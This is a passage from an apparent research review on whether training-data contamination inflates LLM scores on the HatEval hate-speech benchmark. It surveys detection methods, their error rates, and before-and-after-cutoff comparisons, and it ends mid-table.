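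GPT-3.5 with a definition of which groups counted beat GPT-4 without one by seven points. Adding the definition to GPT-3.5's prompt raised the score by 29 points, while switching to GPT-4 without the definition raised it by 22. On this dataset, the wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice between the two models.

The 29-point gain from having the definition would support the contamination argument if GPT-4 had done well because it had already learned the definition. But its score of 64.9 looks more like that of a model with decent general judgement about hate speech that had not learned the definition, or had learned it only vaguely. If GPT-4 had learned it properly, it should have scored about as well as GPT-3.5 did when given it, and probably better, since GPT-4 is the stronger model.

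The obvious check was to run GPT-4 with the definition in its prompt, but the paper reports no such run. Little change in the score would have suggested that GPT-4 already knew the rule, while a jump to the high 70s would have suggested that it didn't.

OpenAI trained both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the same public copies of HatEval were available for both, yet GPT-3.5 scored only 42.6. If its training data included those copies, they did not visibly improve its score. This makes the existence of public copies weaker evidence that contamination raised GPT-4's score. GPT-4 could still have benefited from them, because it is presumably larger and larger models tend to memorise more.

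A definition can also specify more than target groups. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) builds definitions from separate elements to measure how each affects zero-shot classification. One element covers hate expressed indirectly, through irony or stereotypes. Another exempts attacks on somebody's personality, ideas or opinions, much like the exception for individual traits in HatEval's guidelines. Bauer's group describe their longer prompt as adding only the two target groups, so even GPT-3.5's 72.0 may not be the best score a prompt could achieve.

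### What not knowing the definition should cost

The first step of the argument, that a model needs the restriction to do well, is the weakest. Basile and colleagues gathered many of the tweets by keyword, and the most frequent English keywords were "migrant", "refugee", "#buildthatwall", "bitch", "hoe" and "women". Hateful tweets found this way will mostly be about immigrants or women, and for those tweets a general definition of hate speech leads to the same label as HatEval's restricted one.

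The restriction should matter little, even to a perfect judge of hate speech in general who didn't know HatEval's rule. Out of 100 test tweets, 42 are hateful under the rule. If another 10 were hateful towards some other group, the judge would flag 52 tweets, 10 of them wrongly, and get a macro-F1 of 90. For ignorance of the rule alone to bring the score down to 65, about 34 of the 58 "not hateful" tweets would have to contain hate against other groups, which is hard to believe given the keywords.

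Most of GPT-4's errors must then have had other causes. When Atapattu and colleagues examined 299 of the tweets that their own classifier got wrong, the most common problem was missing context. Often a username or pronoun did not reveal whether the target was a woman. They attributed about 3% of the errors to wrong labels in HatEval. GPT-4 will make different mistakes from their classifier, but it also lacks context when it sees only a single tweet.

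The rule raised GPT-3.5's score by 29 points, probably because naming two groups reduced its over-flagging in general, including of tweets that attacked no group. GPT-4 may simply have over-flagged less from the start.

### What memorised labels would look like

A model that had memorised most of the test labels should have scored far above 65. If it had memorised 70% of them and guessed the rest with 50% accuracy, it would have labelled about 85% of the tweets correctly.

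*RAFT* also measured how well people did on the hate task. Crowdworkers received the labelling instructions and 50 labelled examples, then classified 100 tweets, with five people voting on each. Their macro-F1 was 72.2, though with only 100 tweets that could easily be off by nine points in either direction. Attentive readers who know the rules evidently disagree with HatEval's labels fairly often, so a model score of 85 or 90 would have been very suspicious, but GPT-4 scored below the crowdworkers.

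Adding twelve example tweets to the prompt lowered GPT-4's score to 62.8, which also suggests that the model was not recalling labels. If it had been, the examples would probably not have changed its answers, although a longer prompt may interfere with recall.

These arguments count against wholesale memorisation, but much less against the possibility that GPT-4 remembered one label in ten, which might add only about four points to its score. A model can also memorise a tweet and fail to recall it when tested. Barbieri and colleagues anonymised usernames and removed links for TweetEval, while other copies keep the usernames and use different words for the labels. GPT-4 could have trained on a tweet in one form and failed to recognise it in the other. If it had read the tweets without labels, it might have gained only some extra familiarity with the disputes of 2018.

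The score therefore neither shows nor rules out partial contamination. A capable model could plausibly score 65 whether it had seen none of HatEval or a bit of it. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is thus not far from one, and the score should leave a reader believing roughly what the public copies already suggested.

### A test that could decide it

Bauer and colleagues propose a new test set that GPT cannot have seen. For a clean comparison, the new tweets would have to postdate the model's training but otherwise match HatEval in keywords, guidelines, mix of crowdworkers and experts, and proportion of hateful tweets (42%), since macro-F1 depends on that proportion. A contaminated model should do worse on the new tweets than on the old ones.

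Researchers have built new test sets before, though not to this specification. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) used keywords to collect tweets from International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Biphobia and Transphobia in 2022. One person labelled the set's 171 tweets, and only 20 are hateful, so misclassifying one of those 20 lowers recall by five points. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 on newly annotated posts and puts a full definition of hate speech in the prompt. A study would need about a thousand new tweets to detect, with reasonable confidence, a five-point drop in accuracy from HatEval's test set.

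A lower score on newer tweets would not by itself show contamination, because those tweets may just be harder. The study would also need a control, such as a BERT classifier fine-tuned on a different hate-speech dataset, whose training data cannot include HatEval's labels. If both models lost five points, the likely cause would be the new tweets, but if only the large model did, the likely cause would be contamination.

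An even better source of test tweets may be the harmless ones that Basile and colleagues left out when they raised the share of hateful tweets from about 10%. If that figure holds for the English test collection, its 1,260 hateful tweets came with about 11,000 harmless ones, of which the published test set contains 1,740. The rest would have the same topics, dates and annotators, but no published labels. If a model wrongly flagged a clearly smaller share of the published harmless tweets than of the unpublished ones, the natural explanation would be that it had memorised the labels. This test would work only if the organisers still have the unpublished tweets and chose at random which ones to publish.

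Whoever runs such a test should send the tweets through a channel whose terms forbid training on them, as *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* advises. Otherwise, the new test set may be usable for only one round of models.

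## Asking a model to reproduce a benchmark

Checking whether a model can reproduce an existing test set takes less work than building a new one. If GPT-4 had memorised HatEval, it might be able to finish a HatEval tweet from the first few words. The tester needs only the dataset and ordinary access to the model, so the check works even on hosted models whose owners keep the training data secret.

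### Guided instruction

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, turned the idea into a procedure called guided instruction:

1. Draw ten random items from one split of a dataset, such as its test set.
2. Cut each item short. If it consists of a pair of sentences, keep the first.
3. Give the model the name of the dataset, the split, the item's label and its first part, and tell it to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset.
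4. Ask again with a general prompt that names neither the dataset nor the split.
5. Compare both continuations with the real one.

One example comes from WNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. The first part describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." When the prompt named WNLI, GPT-4 wrote the dataset's next sentence word for word, "The cat waited at the top." With the general prompt, it wrote a longer sentence of its own.

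Golchin and Surdeanu tried two rules for deciding whether a whole split is contaminated. The first flags the split if naming the dataset in the prompt brings the continuations significantly closer to the originals. It measures closeness with either ROUGE-L, which counts words shared in the same order, or BLEURT, which estimates similarity of meaning. The second rule uses only the prompt that names the dataset. It flags the split if GPT-4 judges at least one of the ten continuations to be an exact match or at least two to be nearly exact.

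They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both splits of seven datasets, which contained reviews, news, summaries and sentence pairs, but no tweets. The table shows how often each rule agreed with two human experts.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, ROUGE-L | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Overlap, BLEURT | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

The GPT-4 judge's score of 13 out of 14 for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that it can detect contamination. The experts found only one contaminated split for that model, and the judge missed it, so a program that always answered "clean" would have scored the same. The result for GPT-4 is stronger evidence, because the experts considered seven of its 14 splits contaminated and the judge's labels matched theirs on every one.

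But the experts had not seen the training data either. They read the same continuations and applied the same rule as the judge, so the table shows that GPT-4 can recognise a copy about as well as people can. Two smaller experiments came closer to testing the method itself. Golchin and Surdeanu deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, and it then reproduced exactly at least one item from each. GPT-4 also produced near-copies of questions from GSM-8K's training set, which OpenAI had admitted using. Both show that the method can catch real contamination, but neither measures how often it raises false alarms.

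Golchin and Surdeanu argue that if naming the dataset improves a model's continuations, only contamination can explain it, but the improvement could also come from the style that the name conveys. WNLI's second sentences typically repeat part of the first with the pronoun replaced by a noun, so a model that had only read a description of WNLI could have written "The cat waited at the top."

This experiment used the same dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Bauer's group later ran on HatEval. GPT-4 reproduced material from seven splits and GPT-3.5 from one, so GPT-4 apparently memorised much more. This weakens the argument that, because public copies of HatEval did not visibly help GPT-3.5, they are unlikely to have helped GPT-4. Asking the models to reproduce ten HatEval tweets would have been a quick test, but OpenAI has since retired both versions.

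### Reciting a dataset from the beginning

In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to generate the first entries of a named dataset split in a given format, without giving it any text to continue. For CoNLL-03, a collection of news sentences in which annotators tagged the names of people, places and organisations, ChatGPT returned the first training sentence with every tag correct. It could also generate parts of the validation and test sets, including annotation errors such as "China" tagged as a person.

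Reproduced annotation errors are the most convincing evidence that a model has seen the benchmark, because a capable model can work out the correct tags itself but is very unlikely to make the annotators' mistakes by coincidence.

For some other datasets, ChatGPT got only the format right. When asked for ACE05, it produced plausible document identifiers and a sentence that does not exist in the dataset. Sainz and colleagues call such cases "suspicious" and use "contaminated" only when the model recites text and labels. They tested nine datasets, none of them on hate speech.

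The first entries of a dataset are also more likely than later ones to appear outside it, because papers and tutorials often print them as examples. When Sainz and colleagues searched ROOTS, the open corpus behind the BLOOM language model, the only part of the CoNLL-03 dataset they found was its first sentence, with its tags. A model trained on that corpus could reproduce the opening without having seen the rest.

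The prompt also stopped working on newer models. When Golchin and Surdeanu tried it on GPT-4, all 14 splits came out as "suspicious", probably because OpenAI's filters against reproducing copyrighted text blocked the output.

### The order of the examples

In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed a statistical test that does not require the model to recite the benchmark. According to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), the test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a dataset in its published order than to the same examples shuffled. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically give it a higher probability.

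The tester computes the probability of the whole text in the published order, then repeats this for many random shuffles. With $n$ shuffles, of which $k$ are at least as probable as the published order, a standard p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + n}$$

If a model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 199 shuffles, $p$ is 1/200, or 0.005. For a file the model has never seen, the published order is equivalent to a random shuffle and has only a 1 in 200 chance of ranking first, so *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) credits tests of this kind with provable control over false positives. The guarantee fails if the order carries information. In a file sorted by date or topic, each tweet helps to predict the next, so even a model that had never seen the file might assign the original order a higher probability.

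This method works better for tweets than completion does, because thousands of short texts can together give a clear signal and the model doesn't have to write anything. But the tester needs the model's probabilities for the entire text, and OpenAI did not give Bauer's group the full probabilities even for a single next token. Also, a positive result on TweetEval's file of test tweets would show only text contamination, because the labels are in a separate file.

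### How often the detectors are wrong

Several newer detectors also rely on a model's probabilities. LLM Dataset Inference tests whether a suspect dataset is, on the whole, easier for the model to predict than a comparison set that was not in its training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same with an artificial comparison set, for cases where no real one exists. CoDeC places another item from the same dataset before each item. This usually makes the item easier to predict if the dataset is new to the model, but if the model was trained on the dataset, it may make no difference or make prediction harder. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), who developed CoDeC, call it practical and accurate in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*.

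An independent test was much less favourable. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran the three detectors on 25 models, and the detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). In one part of the study, they used Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and gave the detectors sets of 2,000 documents. Half of the sets had been in the training data and half had not.

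| Detector | Correct, out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 | Missed one training set at all four model sizes |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 | Missed every training set and flagged one unseen set at all four sizes |
| CoDeC | 16 | Flagged everything |

CoDeC can suggest that a model knows a kind of data, but not that it has seen a particular test set, because the training and test parts of a dataset resemble each other and training on one makes both look familiar. CoDeC also measures how predictable the text is, not whether the label is right, so its logic doesn't readily apply to GPT-4, whose HatEval score fell by two points when Bauer's group added examples. The examples lowered both GPT models' scores on OLID too, so the drop was not unique to HatEval.

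LLM Dataset Inference did well because it had a proper comparison set. Zarzecki and colleagues found that without one, it wrongly flags ordinary differences between two sets of texts as signs of training. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in tests of whether a model has seen individual texts. HatEval's training tweets would be a bad comparison set for its test tweets, since the two differ so much. The problem with OLID is size, since its test set has 860 texts and the set-up in the 2026 study used at least 1,250.

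*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) audited completion tests by giving seven open models the first part of mathematics problems and checking whether they produced the rest. How often a model was flagged depended heavily on how much text was missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a flag rate of 31.5% when eight or fewer words were left, but only 5.5% when at least 25 were. To count false alarms, Anand used 60 recent competition problems, most of which the models could not have seen.

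| Share of the problem given | Falsely flagged, exact match | Falsely flagged, ROUGE-L of 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

Some models can finish a benchmark item because the ending is easy to guess. Anand therefore recommends giving at most 60% of the text, leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete, and running the same items through models from other families. If they can all finish an item, that is weak evidence that any one of them has memorised it.

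The test can also miss contamination. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in one benchmark word for word. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model fine-tuned from it, could complete only 1.6% in a way that models from other families could not roughly match. Anand suggests that such a model may keep the benefit of contamination after losing the ability to recite. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) similarly reports that a model can have trained on a table of data and work well with it yet show no evidence of memorisation.

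A clean result can also mean that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of seen items, $\alpha_{\min}$, that a detector will find 80% of the time while raising a false alarm 5% of the time:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items tested and $e$ is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. With a moderate gap of 0.5, a test on all of HatEval could detect contamination of about 9% or more, and a test on all of OLID about 17% or more. These figures are rough, because when Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose sample sizes, the results missed their targets in all nine cases that passed their validity checks.

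### Why tweets are hard to test

Cutting a 20-word tweet at 60% leaves eight words to reproduce, the length at which Anand found the most flags. To leave 15 words, a tweet would need at least 38, and many are shorter. HatEval is especially hard to test this way because its organisers collected tweets with keywords such as "#buildthatwall", so a model can often guess the end of a slogan from its beginning. TweetEval also replaces usernames with a standard placeholder, which a model can guess just as easily.

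These lucky guesses matter because Golchin and Surdeanu's better rule flags a split for a single exact match in ten. Suppose a model completes 8.6% of unseen items exactly, as in Anand's test with 80% of the text given. The chance of at least one match in ten is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.086)^{10} \approx 0.59$$

so the rule would flag a clean dataset more often than not. The rate for tweets is unknown and could be lower, since many of Anand's problems end in a stock request such as "Find m+n". But anyone who runs the test on HatEval should also run it on new tweets with the same keywords.

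Even a perfect recitation would not show that the model had learned the label. Guided instruction puts the label in the prompt, on the assumption that a model trained on an item was also trained on its label. That assumption is reasonable for WNLI, whose sentence pairs were written for a dataset, but not for tweets, which were on Twitter without labels before anyone annotated them. Asking the model for the label as well doesn't help much, because it could get the label right by classifying the tweet.

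Reproducing labels that look wrong would be better evidence of memorisation, as with "China" in CoNLL-03. HatEval has some, such as the "hate" label on a plain statement that Austria proposes to send troops to stop migrants. If a model gave many of these odd labels but switched to sensible ones for reworded versions of the tweets, it would probably have memorised the originals.

Developers train chat models to avoid slurs, so a model may refuse to complete a hateful tweet it has memorised, or replace the slur with a milder word, which prevents an exact match. A tester who counted either response as a failure to remember would underestimate contamination, especially among hateful tweets.

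A multiple-choice test avoids this problem. In the Data Contamination Quiz, also by Golchin and Surdeanu, the model must pick out the original text from versions with a few words changed. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) applied the quiz to online posts containing queer slang. These posts are closer to tweets than anything in the other studies. The estimated contamination was 57% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 11% to 17% for two Llama models, and zero for Qwen3-32B.

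The paper treats these figures as a preliminary indication of how much material of this kind each model trained on, but even that may overstate what they show. Changing single words in a slang-heavy post can make it sound wrong, so a model that knows the slang well could pick the original without having seen it. Repeating the test on new posts in the same slang would show how often this happens.

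### What the contamination databases record

Public databases of contamination test results contain almost nothing on hate speech. The largest effort, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues' *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), compiled 566 entries on 91 datasets from 23 contributors. Its tables of contaminated corpora and models do not list HatEval, OLID, TweetEval or two other widely used collections of abusive posts, HateXplain and Jigsaw. One chart has a category called "hate-speech-detection", but the report does not name a dataset for it. The category may be a tag on a broad collection of tasks.

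The entries also show how much the result depends on the detection method. The CONDA report lists AG News, IMDB, Yelp and SAMSum as contaminating GPT-3.5, although Golchin and Surdeanu's experts and their GPT-4 judge considered the model uncontaminated by all four. The database accepts results from any documented method and counts anything above 0% as contamination.

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches large web corpora for the text of benchmarks instead of questioning models. Its core list has 24 benchmarks on knowledge, mathematics, code and reading, and none on hate speech or offensive language. The results vary greatly between web crawls. For GSM-8K, the share of entries found was 0.7% in one 2025 crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. Knowing that a model trained on "the web" up to some year is therefore little help in judging whether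 it saw a given test set. Anyone can submit a dataset from Hugging Face for checking, so TweetEval would be easy to add.

A missing label in the *LM Contamination Index*, a database that Sainz and colleagues started in 2023, means that nobody ran an experiment, so these gaps do not mean that the hate-speech datasets are clean. According to its documentation, the index is incomplete, and researchers should run a small test themselves before they rely on a benchmark.

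### How much memorised labels add to a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share $f$ of the test items and answers those with accuracy $p$, while its accuracy on the rest is $s$. Its observed accuracy is

$$(1-f)s + fp$$

With $f = 0.3$, $s = 0.65$ and $p = 0.95$, the score is 0.455 + 0.285 = 0.74. Contamination has added $f(p-s) = 0.09$, or nine points. This assumes that without memorisation the model would have scored 0.65 on the memorised items too. If those items are easier than the rest, perhaps because they are widely quoted, the true gain is smaller.

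The formula is only an approximation for macro-F1. Accuracy is an average over tweets, so each tweet contributes separately, but F1 is a ratio of counts, and one corrected answer changes the scores of both classes. For example, when a model stops flagging a harmless tweet, recall for "not hateful" and precision for "hateful" both rise.

The difference is largest for a lopsided model such as GPT-3.5 on HatEval when prompted without examples. In the earlier reconstruction, it correctly flagged 41 of 42 hateful tweets but recognised only 8 of 58 harmless ones. The table shows what would happen if it had also memorised 30% of the tweets in each class and classified 95% of the memorised tweets correctly.

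| | Hateful tweets right, of 42 | Harmless tweets right, of 58 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing memorised | 41.0 | 8.0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 30% memorised | 40.7 | 22.1 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The formula gives the right accuracy, but putting 0.43 in place of $s$ would predict a macro-F1 of 0.58, three points too low.

The score also depends on which tweets the model memorised. A model that correctly classifies 80% of hateful tweets and 54% of harmless ones has a macro-F1 of about 0.65 on HatEval. If it memorises 30% of the test set, spread evenly across the classes, its score rises to 0.74, as expected from the formula. If all the memorised tweets are hateful, the score rises only to 0.69, and if they are all harmless, it rises to 0.77.

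If GPT-4's score on HatEval without contamination were 0.60, memorising about 14% of the labels would raise it to roughly the 0.65 that Bauer's group observed. A random sample of ten tweets, as used in guided instruction, would include none of the memorised tweets about a fifth of the time.

### Experiments that contaminate a model on purpose

Estimating the values in the formula requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers train a model with and without the test items and compare the results. Palavalli and colleagues ran such an experiment with GPT-2 and found that much of the benefit came from training on similar material rather than from the test answers.

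*Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) describes an experiment that added test sentences from LibriSpeech, a speech-recognition benchmark, to language models' training text. The models became more likely to generate those sentences and less likely to generate others from the benchmark. If contamination affects classification the same way, it would raise $p$ and lower $s$, and the observed score would overstate the model's ability on new posts by more than the formula gives.

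Contamination may affect larger models more. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work by Kocyigit and colleagues on machine translation in which contamination severely inflated scores and larger models were more sensitive to it. The size of the effect is probably different for hate speech, because a memorised label replaces only a choice between two words rather than the difficult work of translating a whole sentence.

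The form of a leak also affects how easily it can be detected. Shihab and colleagues added four copies each of 200 items from SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, to the training text of a small Pythia model and compared them with 200 held-out items. Exact copies left the clearest trace, followed by paraphrases and then by copies with the words shuffled. When they leaked only the answers, the apparent trace turned out to be drift that also appeared in the clean model. The experiment did not measure how much the leak raised benchmark scores, but it suggests that a leak of TweetEval's separate label file would be hard to detect from a model's behaviour.

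Hate-speech papers mostly mention contamination as a caveat. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), which trains models on a combination of hate-speech datasets, acknowledges that contamination may inflate performance on some tasks. None of these experiments measures $p$ and $s$ for HatEval, but doing so would not be difficult. A researcher could continue training an open model on general text mixed with a random half of the test tweets and their labels, then score the two halves separately. An identical run without the tweets would give the clean score, and repeating the experiment without the labels would separate their effect from that of the text.

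## Scores on datasets released before and after training

A model cannot have memorised a test set that did not exist when its developer collected the training data. If models score well on datasets older than their training data and poorly on newer ones of similar difficulty, contamination is a plausible explanation. This check needs only the test scores, the dataset's release date and the date the training data was collected, so it works on hosted models. It may also detect contamination in a model that cannot reproduce any of the test set.

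### Beating the majority baseline

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) applied the check to 12 models and 16 classification datasets. Five of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and seven were open models such as BLOOM and LLaMA. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive and whether two sentences mean the same thing, but none involves hate speech. Of the 192 possible pairs of a model and a dataset, 136 have a dataset released before the developer collected the model's training data, and 56 have one released afterwards.

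Average scores would have let a few datasets with extreme results dominate, so Li and Flanigan counted how often a model beat the majority baseline. This is the accuracy of a program that gives every item the most common label (58% on HatEval). The scores in the paper's appendix give these counts:

| | Older datasets: baseline beaten | Newer datasets: baseline beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67 of 136 (49%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |
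| Few-shot | 91 of 136 (67%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |

Both differences are statistically significant. Li and Flanigan attribute them to task contamination, which can occur even when the test items were not in the training data. A comparison of two GPT-3 versions supports this explanation. Scores rose from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 on datasets released before 2021 but fell on later ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have raised both.

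### Were the newer datasets harder?

Researchers tend to publish datasets that are hard for current models, so the newer ones could be harder. To guard against this, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be hard for language models and tested fine-tuned models on the rest. A dataset's release year explained only 0.1% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' accuracy (R² = 0.001).

The newer datasets are therefore unlikely to be harder to learn from thousands of labelled examples, but they could still be harder to label from a short prompt. One of them, FOMC, involves classifying statements from the US central bank as "hawkish" or "dovish", and another is about the validity of legal wills. A fine-tuned model learns the annotators' conventions from the training set, as it would on HatEval, but a prompted model has to guess them.

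Some failures also look like problems with answer format. The open model Fairseq MoE scored 0.0% zero-shot on two news sentiment datasets with three labels, where random guessing would score about 33%, presumably because it didn't reply with any of the labels. The original GPT-3 scored 0.3% on film reviews without examples and 91.7% with them. Forcing the models to choose one of the labels, as Bauer's group did, would have separated these failures from real misunderstandings.

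Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, controlled for difficulty more directly. They tested GPT-3.5 on translating questions into SQL, a database query language, using the public benchmark Spider and a new dataset they wrote with similar databases and the same mix of difficulty levels. They encrypted the new dataset to keep it out of web crawls. Ten people who knew SQL tried to pick the correct translation for a sample of questions from each dataset, averaging 91% accuracy on Spider and 94% on the new dataset. The new dataset was therefore no harder for people, but GPT-3.5 did significantly worse on it. The same design would suit hate speech detection, with new posts labeled under the old annotation guidelines.

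Li and Flanigan also make the stronger claim that models rarely beat the majority baseline by a significant margin when contamination is impossible. They looked at pairs of a model and a newer dataset in which the model could not produce examples of the task on request. The model did significantly better than the baseline in only one of these 51 pairs. But 44 of the pairs involve open models or the two earliest versions of GPT-3, and only two involve GPT-3.5, the strongest model in the study, so the result is weak evidence of what a capable model can do with an unfamiliar task.

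They describe the method as having high recall and low precision. It should catch most contamination that raises scores, but it will also produce false alarms, because other things change over time too. Searching the training data or getting a model to recite the test set gives convincing evidence when it finds a match, but it misses a lot of contamination.

### Later models

The newest models in the study date from March 2023. Later tests of the same kind give mixed results, and none of those described here uses hate speech datasets.

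Some studies still find lower scores on newer tasks. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java programming tasks from before its training cutoff (the date its training data ends) and 32.8% of later ones. Its score also fell in Scala, but not in OCaml or Haskell, which have much less code online. That pattern fits contamination, although GPT-4o's OCaml and Haskell scores were low throughout and had less room to fall.

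Other studies find no clear drop in scores on newer material. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) reports no significant difference between word puzzles from before and after December 2024. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that code models sometimes do better on data from after their training cutoff. *InteractBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three other configurations on competitive programming, and their scores changed only gradually with the age of the problems. This last test is not very sensitive to a sudden drop, because each point on its curves averages all problems from a given year onwards.

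An experiment by Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, helps to explain the disagreement. They collected mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn the theorems into 1,643 multi-step questions. Eight models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs. The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. The three models they tested on these scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. Drops this small could be chance, but three older models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points on a similar set.

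Zhang and colleagues also took programming problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop and had o4-mini reword them without changing the solutions. The reworded problems no longer produced a clear drop, so the drop seems to depend on the wording being nearly the same as in the training data.

The absence of a drop therefore doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. To check directly, the group used OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. So a test can draw on material that the model trained on and still show no sign of it. Li and Flanigan's claim of high recall therefore seems too optimistic. This problem would affect HatEval less, because TweetEval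 reproduces HatEval's tweets almost word for word.

A model can also score lower on newer data without having seen the older test set in training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models on forecasting questions. On 94 questions whose answers came too late for any model's training data, the ranking differed a lot from the one on the original 208 questions, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. A model trained on the news will "predict" events it has read about, even if it has never seen the benchmark. For hate speech, the comparable advantage would be knowing the people and disputes that a tweet mentions, since the tweet's label isn't in the news.

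Newer models may also do better on old benchmarks because their developers trained them for that type of question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 models and found that, given the same amount of training computation, those released after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on a general-knowledge test and 19 points higher on school mathematics. When they fine-tuned every model on the same large set of practice questions, the gap disappeared. They suspect that this kind of training matters more than leaked test items. They propose fine-tuning all models before comparing them, which would work for hate speech, but the test would no longer be zero-shot.

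The 2024 finding therefore holds only in part. Release date still affects some scores, especially where the test reuses public text verbatim, but there is no sign of a general collapse on new material. o4-mini correctly answered about 40% of the rewritten physics questions from after its training cutoff, which had no majority label it could guess by default.

Cutoff dates have also become less reliable. A stated cutoff usually refers to pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and developers often add newer data in later stages. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 with a stated cutoff of January 2025, and *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) notes that the July 2025 physics olympiad could have entered its later training. *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that many models have several partial cutoffs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found no stated cutoff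 from some developers, including DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen, in the sources it examined, and cutoffs as late as June 2026 from others. A cutoff that late leaves only a few months of test material that is certain to be new.

HatEval and OLID were both released in 2019, before GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their successors were trained. A before-and-after test of these models therefore has to compare their scores on HatEval and OLID with their scores on newer hate-speech datasets. The contamination database by Sainz and colleagues links GPT-4 mainly to test sets published between 2018 and 2022, but it has no result for HatEval or OLID.

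### Leakage through use

A dataset published after the cutoff can still reach a model if researchers submit its test posts as prompts and the owner trains the next version on them. Researchers usually submit the posts without labels, but the owner may add labels later. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen. OpenAI hired people to write good replies to users' prompts and to rank the model's own replies. If a prompt asks whether a tweet is hateful, a person who writes a good reply is labelling the tweet, and that label would often match the dataset's.

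The FOMC dataset came out in 2023, after OpenAI had collected the training data for the GPT-3 models, yet several of them did well on it. Li and Flanigan suspect that it leaked through its creators, who had tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it. OpenAI may have used their prompts for an update. FOMC accounts for four of the seven cases in which a model beat the zero-shot baseline on a newer dataset.

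This evidence is weak. The four scores were between 53% and 62%, against a baseline of 49%. The best came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI released in January 2022, so either the dataset's creators ran their tests long before publication or OpenAI later changed the model without renaming it. Three of the models could also produce examples of the task on request, but Li and Flanigan did not require these to match real items in the dataset, so a model that had learned the meaning of "hawkish" elsewhere could have made them up.

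A few labelled examples in the training data might raise a model's score, but the evidence from Alpaca, an open model based on LLaMA, is inconclusive. Its fine-tuning data contained eight examples of judging sentiment in the style of the film-review task, and it scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. But it also gained 24.2 points on a dataset for which Li and Flanigan found no examples, so the eight examples may not explain the higher film-review score.

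### Successive versions of ChatGPT

Aiyappa and colleagues looked for leakage through use by comparing early versions of ChatGPT on stance detection, the task of deciding whether a tweet is for or against a target such as Hillary Clinton or the legalisation of abortion. In December 2022, Bowen Zhang, Daijun Ding and Liwen Jing had posted an evaluation of ChatGPT on two stance datasets, SemEval-2016 and P-Stance. If OpenAI had trained on the prompts from that evaluation, later versions should have done better on both datasets.

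The group tested the 30 January 2023 version on 860 tweets from SemEval-2016. They wanted to add 2,157 tweets from P-Stance, but OpenAI had already replaced that version, so they tested the 13 February version on both datasets. The table gives the average change from the December evaluation, in points. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for the classes "for" and "against", while micro-F1 pools the right and wrong answers for both classes into one score.

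| Version | SemEval-2016, micro-F1 | SemEval-2016, macro-F1 | P-Stance, micro-F1 | P-Stance, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
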